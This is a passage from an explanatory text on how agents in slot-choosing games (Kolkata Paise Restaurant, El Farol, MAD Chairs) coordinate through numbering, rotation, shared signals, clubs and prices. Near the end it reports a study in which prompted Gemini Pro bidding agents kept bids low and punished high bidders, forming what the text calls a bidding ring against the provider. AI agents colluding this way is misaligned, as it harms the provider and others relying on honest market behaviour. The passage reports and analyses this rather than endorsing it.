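Retries, queues and schedulers help agents that can wait. Agents with a single attempt need a way to coordinate beforehand, and the fifth premise behind the 37% loss is that they have none. An owner who runs all the agents can coordinate them with a list of numbers. Rival owners can use the same method, but each needs a reason to keep to it.

The table gives utilization for a large population with as many agents as equal slots, if everyone involved keeps to the arrangement.

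| Arrangement | Utilization | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None, so all agents choose at random | 63% | – |
| The same price for every slot | 63% | Agents with little money |
| Half of the agents avoid one another | 70% | Agents that would have to pay to join |
| Two owners, each coordinating half of the agents | 75% | – |
| Numbered agents and a common list of slots | 100% | With unequal slots, agents that get a poor one |
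| The same, with rotation | 100% | With unequal slots, agents that could hold on to a good one |

### Numbering one owner's agents

The owner gives each of N agents a different number from 1 to N and the same list of slots, and tells agent $i$ to take slot $i$. Every slot has an agent from the first round on, and the agents exchange no messages during play. Biswas and colleagues describe the same solution using a dictator who lines everyone up and sends each person to the restaurant that matches their place in the queue. If the group stays the same, the dictator has to do this only once.

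Agents need more than unique names to avoid choosing the same slot. Software often identifies agents by long random strings. If each agent converted its own string into a slot number, for example by dividing by N and taking the remainder, the results would be practically random and the fleet would again fill only about 63% of the slots. To get a number that no other agent has, an agent needs the full list of active agents, which it can sort to find its own place.

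Numbering also works only if every agent sees the slots in the same order. Shuffling the list separately for each agent helps when copies of a model always pick the first entry, but it defeats numbering, because agents with different numbers can then choose the same slot.

Small failures do little damage. If 5% of the agents crash before choosing, 5% of the slots stay empty. If 10% of a large fleet ignore their numbers and choose at random, 91% of the slots are still in use. With LLM agents, the safest method is to state each agent's slot in its prompt, because weaker models may not work out the slot from a label.

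### Taking turns among rival owners

If slots differ in quality, fixed numbers give the same agent the best slot every time. Rotation prevents this by moving every agent one place along the list each round, and the last agent back to the start. Ghosh and colleagues call this the "fair social norm", and it produces the cyclically fair outcome described earlier. Besides their numbers, the agents need only a shared count of the rounds. An agent whose count is off by one collides with its neighbour and leaves one slot empty.

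A single owner may not care about fairness between its agents, and may prefer to give the best slot to the most urgent job. But rotation makes it much easier for rival owners to agree. Suppose the two agents from earlier, with slots worth 1 and 0.8, value each round at 0.99 times the one before. Under a fixed assignment, the agent with the better slot gets 20 more than the other over the whole game. If they alternate, the agent that starts at the better slot gets only about 0.1 more, so the owners have little reason to dispute the starting order.

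Rotation works without punishment if the worst slot is worth more than half as much as the best. Each round's assignment is then a Nash equilibrium by itself, so even a completely impatient agent would follow the schedule as long as the others do.

But the other agents may not keep to the schedule if one agent breaks it. Suppose agent 1 goes to the better slot in every round. If agent 2 keeps to the schedule, agent 1 averages 0.75, less than the 0.9 it would get by taking turns. But agent 2 averages only 0.65, and could get 0.8 by giving up its turns at the better slot. Agent 1 would then get 1 in every round. Danassis and Faltings (2018), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, call agent 1's behavior a "bully" strategy. An owner can protect its agent by programming it to keep taking its turns, provided that rival owners know and believe this.

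When the worse slot is worth less than half of the better one, rotation does need a threat. With slots worth 1 and 0.4, the agent whose turn it is at the worse slot would gain 0.1 by joining the other. The agents can agree that after any such move they will both go to the better slot forever, where each expects 0.5 per round. This threat is credible because neither would then gain by leaving. If agents value each round at $\delta$ times the one before, it is enough to compare two rounds, since the pattern repeats. Keeping to the schedule is worthwhile if

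$$u_2+\delta u_1\ \ge\ \frac{u_1}{2}+\delta\frac{u_1}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2u_2}{u_1}.$$

The threshold is 0.2 when the slots are worth 1 and 0.4, and it rises to 0.8 if the worse slot is worth only 0.1. Patient agents can therefore remove even the waste caused by incentives, which better information could not.

Banerjee and colleagues design strategies that sustain rotation in larger groups as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so agents would still want to follow them after any history of play, including a violation. Their analysis assumes a small group in which everyone interacts with everyone else. In a fleet of 1,000, each agent gets the best slot once every 1,000 rounds, and the group may struggle to tell who broke the schedule.

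### A shared random signal

Two agents that meet only once can't take turns, but they can toss a coin that both can see. On heads, agent 1 takes the slot worth 1 and agent 2 the slot worth 0.8. On tails, they do the reverse. Each expects 0.9, compared with 2/3 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and they never collide.

Neither agent gains by ignoring the coin, because heads and tails each lead to one of the game's two pure equilibria. Following the coin is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and it is fair and fully efficient. It works only if the agents know which of them is agent 1, since otherwise both would interpret heads as the same instruction. A mediator could instead toss the coin privately and tell each agent where to go.

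*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) gives an example in which the coin makes an even bigger difference. Two agents share one radio channel. An agent that transmits alone gets 1, one that stays quiet gets 0, and if both transmit, each loses $c$. In the mixed equilibrium, each transmits with probability $1/(1+c)$, and both average zero because the expected loss from collisions cancels the expected gain from transmitting alone. If a coin flip decides which one transmits, each averages 0.5.

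### Learning what a signal means

Cigler and Faltings also show how larger groups can use a signal without agreeing in advance on what it means. The signal can be any number that all agents see, such as a clock reading or the decimals of a share price. There are N agents and $C$ channels, with at least as many agents as channels, and a channel that several agents choose serves none of them. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for every value of the signal:

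1. At the start, every entry is a random channel.
2. When a value appears, the agent transmits on the channel in that entry. If it collides, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with a fixed probability.
3. If the entry is "stay quiet", the agent listens to a random channel. If that channel is free, it writes the channel into the entry.

Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents eventually fill every channel without collisions for every value of the signal, in an expected time that grows only polynomially with the numbers of agents, channels and values. Chance decides who gets a channel under each value, so more values make the outcome fairer. They measure this with the Jain index, which is 1 if all agents transmit equally often. With $K$ signal values, it is

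$$\frac{CK}{CK+N-C}.$$

For 64 agents and 32 channels, the index is 0.5 with one value, because half the agents never transmit. It rises to 0.67 with two values and 0.91 with ten. In the experiments, learning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of values.

When there is a slot for every agent, as in the simplest KPR game, one signal value is enough because no agent has to wait its turn. The signal then adds nothing, and agents are again finding separate slots by trial and error. With 64 agents and 64 signal values, learning took longest when there were also 64 channels. The method has also worked outside simulations. Cigler and Faltings cite a wireless network in which devices used the transmitted data as the signal and got two to three times the throughput of slotted ALOHA.

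A bully, an agent that never backs off, can exploit this scheme, so Danassis and Faltings add monitors that record successful uses and limit each agent to its share. With 64 agents and 32 slots, for example, the signal has two values, and each agent may use a slot under only one of them.

The monitors can enforce this limit with artificial money. Each agent starts with 100 units, and access to a slot costs 100. After a successful use the agent gets 99 back, so it can't afford another slot until the next cycle, when the price falls to 99. An agent that collides gets a full refund and can try again. Danassis and Faltings prove that following the rules is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that an agent can gain at most a small amount by breaking them. But this solution needs an authority that can shut out agents that use a slot without paying, though it has much less to do than a planner.

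### MAD Chairs

*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) describes a repeated game with more players than chairs, in which a player wins only if nobody else chooses the same chair. With five players and four chairs, at most three can win in a round, because the other two must share the remaining chair. If everyone chooses at random, about 1.6 players win on average.

Two of the strategies compared produce three winners without any messages between players. In both, players use public records to order the chairs by how often they have been chosen and to rank each other by "debt", which rises when a player wins while others lose. Under the caste strategy, the players who have won most keep winning. Turn-taking makes those players share a chair and lose, so the ranking keeps changing. In the table, chair 1 is the least popular.

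| Debt | Caste | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Chair 1, wins | Chair 1, loses |
| Second | Chair 2, wins | Chair 1, loses |
| Third | Chair 3, wins | Chair 2, wins |
| Fourth | Chair 4, loses | Chair 3, wins |
| Lowest | Chair 4, loses | Chair 4, wins |

The strategies use the chairs equally well. Under caste, three players always win and two never do, while under turn-taking each player wins 60% of the time in the long run.

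Santos-Lang and Homan argue that turn-taking is also the better strategy for self-interested players. They prove that if turn-taking and caste are the only two strategies, and players switch whenever that improves their long-run results, everybody ends up effectively taking turns. But the proof compares the lowest-ranked caste player's results with what it would get if everyone took turns, and a player that switches alone doesn't get that result. In the table, if the player with the lowest debt switches, it still goes to chair 4 and loses. If the player with the fourth-highest debt switches, it collides at chair 3 and loses. If both switch together, one of them wins. The losers therefore have to coordinate to escape from a caste system, and the players at the top have a strong reason to resist, because their win rate would fall from 100% to 60%.

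Turn-taking is also vulnerable to coalitions. Four of the five players can use private messages to assign themselves the four chairs in a new random order each round. The fifth can spoil only one chair per round, so each member wins 75% of rounds instead of 60%, and the fifth never wins. Santos-Lang and Homan call this "secure gaslighting". They reply that if players may sit out, turn-takers can fill all four chairs and win 80% of the time. But the 75% figure assumes that the excluded player keeps colliding with the others even though it gains nothing. If it sits out instead, every coalition member wins every round. Turn-taking is therefore the fairer norm and a possible equilibrium, but the proof does not show that selfish players would arrive at it.

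Santos-Lang and Homan also tested five language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, GPT-4o mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-V3. They described three past rounds of a five-player game to each model and asked it to recommend a move for every player. They then continued round by round as if the players had followed the advice. The advice from GPT-4o mini and QwQ did not produce even three winners in every round. Claude produced a caste system and Gemini a fixed rotation. DeepSeek also produced a norm, but no convincing justification for it.

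The researchers count all five as failures, which seems harsh on Gemini, because a fixed rotation gives each player in a stable group the same 60% as turn-taking does. They object that a fixed schedule ignores old debts, so players could exploit it by leaving and rejoining at the right moments. Each model planned for the whole group, so the test does not show whether five separate agents would coordinate. The models are also old, and the researchers call the experiments preliminary.

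### Clubs and rival fleets

Agents can also coordinate in part. Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin (2023), in *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*, let some agents form a club whose members always go to different restaurants. The other agents choose at random, and the club doesn't know where they will go. If the club contains a share $\beta$ of a large population, a slot has no member with probability $1-\beta$ and no outsider with probability $e^{-(1-\beta)}$. Utilization is therefore

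$$1-(1-\beta)e^{-(1-\beta)}.$$

| Share in the club | Members served | Outsiders served | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 63% | 63% |
| 25% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| 50% | 79% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 53% | 91% |

Most of the gain in utilization comes from the last agents to join the club. Harlalka and colleagues find that a free club grows until it includes everyone, because members always do better than outsiders. But a club with 1% of the agents improves a member's chance of getting a slot by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so even a modest fee could stop it from growing. If members had to give up 10% of what they get, joining would be worthwhile only once the club had about 23% of the agents.

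A club can also insure its members by taking part of each member's meal and giving it to members who missed out. This works as long as outsiders can't pose as members. If every hungry outsider poses as a member, the club collapses if it starts with less than about 58% of the population, and otherwise still grows to include everyone.

Rival companies that each coordinate their own fleet are like rival clubs. If two companies each run half of the agents and choose their slots independently, both fleets miss a given slot with probability 1/4, so utilization is 75%. With $k$ equal fleets, utilization is $1-(1-1/k)^k$, the same as for $k$ individual agents and $k$ slots. Ten perfectly coordinated fleets fill only 65% of the slots, only slightly more than agents with no coordination.

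A few owners have far less to agree on than thousands of agents do. Two companies can fill every slot if one uses the odd-numbered slots and the other uses the even-numbered ones. If the odd-numbered slots are better, the companies can swap each round.

Without such an agreement, a larger group has an advantage. If two groups have 60% and 40% of the agents, their members get served 80% and 70% of the time, respectively, which gives agents a reason to join the larger one. *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* studies agents that switch only if the difference in service rates exceeds some tolerance. In simulations that started with two equal groups of 50 or 100 agents, one group took over through chance differences when the tolerance was below about 18 percentage points. Above that, both groups usually survived and the waste between them remained.

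### Prices and provider incentives

A price can correct the crowding at better slots. In the earlier example, with two agents and slots worth 1 and 0.6, selfish agents choose the better slot too often and collect 1.125 out of a possible 1.6. If whoever gets the better slot has to pay 0.29, they choose it with probability 0.625, which is the best probability when both agents use the same one. The total then rises to 1.225, counting the payment as income for the provider. The remaining loss occurs because the agents choose independently, and a posted price that is the same for both cannot remove it.

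An auction can remove the loss, because the auctioneer collects bids and gives each slot to one bidder. The auctioneer is then a planner who allocates slots by money. Slots go to the agents whose owners will pay the most, so a wealthy owner's trivial job can displace a poor owner's urgent one. Equal budgets of artificial money, as in Danassis and Faltings's scheme, avoid this, but then an agent with an urgent job has no more to spend than any other.

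Polenakis and colleagues extend El Farol so that the bar sets its own prices. In each period the bar chooses a discount, and customers decide whether to come based on the price and the people they saw on earlier visits. The bar learns from attendance and revenue, and tries to maximize long-run profit while staying within capacity and keeping attendance and profit above set minimums.

The paper offers arguments, without simulations, data or a proof that the bar and its customers settle into stable behavior. Payments only move money between customers and the bar, so total welfare depends on attendance. Pricing could help if attendance often misses the best level, but a bar with market power may also charge so much that too few people come. Prices and attendance could also cycle, with a discount drawing a crowd, the crowd putting people off, and the bar offering another discount.

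Even a well-chosen price controls only average demand. Suppose 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If 60 go on average, more than 60 show up on about 46% of evenings. A higher price that reduces the average to 55 cuts that to about 13%, but leaves more seats empty on a typical evening.

### False identities and changing membership

Numbering the agents assumes that each one has only one number. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) calls a game Sybil-proof if players can always do at least as well with one identity as with several. In KPR with numbered agents, if the slots are equal and there is one for everyone, an agent has no reason to cheat by taking extra numbers, because it already gets everything it needs.

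When slots are scarce, however, an agent can gain by secretly registering a second identity. If 200 agents share 100 slots by a random draw each round, each agent gets a slot half the time. An agent with a second identity raises its chance to about 75%. If every agent registers twice, about 12 slots per round go to agents that already have one, and each agent's chance falls to 44%. A single owner of all the agents can prevent this by issuing the identities itself. Rival owners need someone to verify identities, or a fee high enough to make a second one unprofitable.

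Arrivals and departures can also leave slots empty if agents work out their numbers from a sorted list. A newcomer near the top moves everyone below it down one place. While only half of the agents have the new list, about a quarter of the affected slots stay empty. Giving newcomers the numbers of agents that have left avoids the problem.

Learned assignments are harder to update. Cigler and Faltings tested agents that shared a single channel and joined one at a time, after the others had settled. The last quarter to join got about 4.5 times as much access as the first quarter when newcomers started by transmitting under every signal value, but only about a fifth as much when newcomers started cautiously.

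Restarts, in which an agent forgets its table, can be worse. With 32 agents, one channel and 160 signal values, throughput fell to that of random access when an agent had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of restarting each round. With 16 channels, restarts did much less damage, because each affected only a small part of the capacity. Signal errors mattered less, and throughput fell noticeably only when agents misread the signal about one time in ten.

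### When coordination becomes collusion

Agents that can coordinate to fill slots may also coordinate to pay less for them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tests this with agents running Gemini Pro that bid for shares of a divisible resource. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. In an example from the study, two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half and a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their payoffs rise to 0.9.

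Agents told to maximize only their immediate payoff settled at the Nash equilibrium. Other agents were told that lower bids would benefit everyone, and were advised to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish high ones. These agents came close to the highest joint payoff over three successive trials of ten rounds. This is weak evidence that agents would discover such cooperation themselves, because the prompt described the strategy.

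The bidders' cooperation also did nothing for utilization, because the agents always shared the whole resource. At bids of 0.1, the provider's income falls from 1 to 0.2, so to the provider this cooperation is a bidding ring. In KPR, by contrast, agents that avoid one another fill slots that would otherwise sit idle, although a group that coordinates this way also lowers outsiders' chances of getting a slot.

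An agent in a bidding ring can gain by breaking it. If one agent bids 0.1, the other can raise its payoff from 0.9 to about 1.2 by bidding 0.35. In a related game, in which agents chose how much to produce, the researchers made one agent's opponent overproduce in one round and cut back in the next. The agent retaliated, then cooperated again. Near the end of the game, when agents had little left to lose, they began to defect without intervention.

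In larger groups, agents cooperated if they could see each other's individual actions, but not if they saw only the total. A provider could therefore make collusion harder by publishing only totals, because rival owners who take turns would have more trouble seeing who had broken the schedule.
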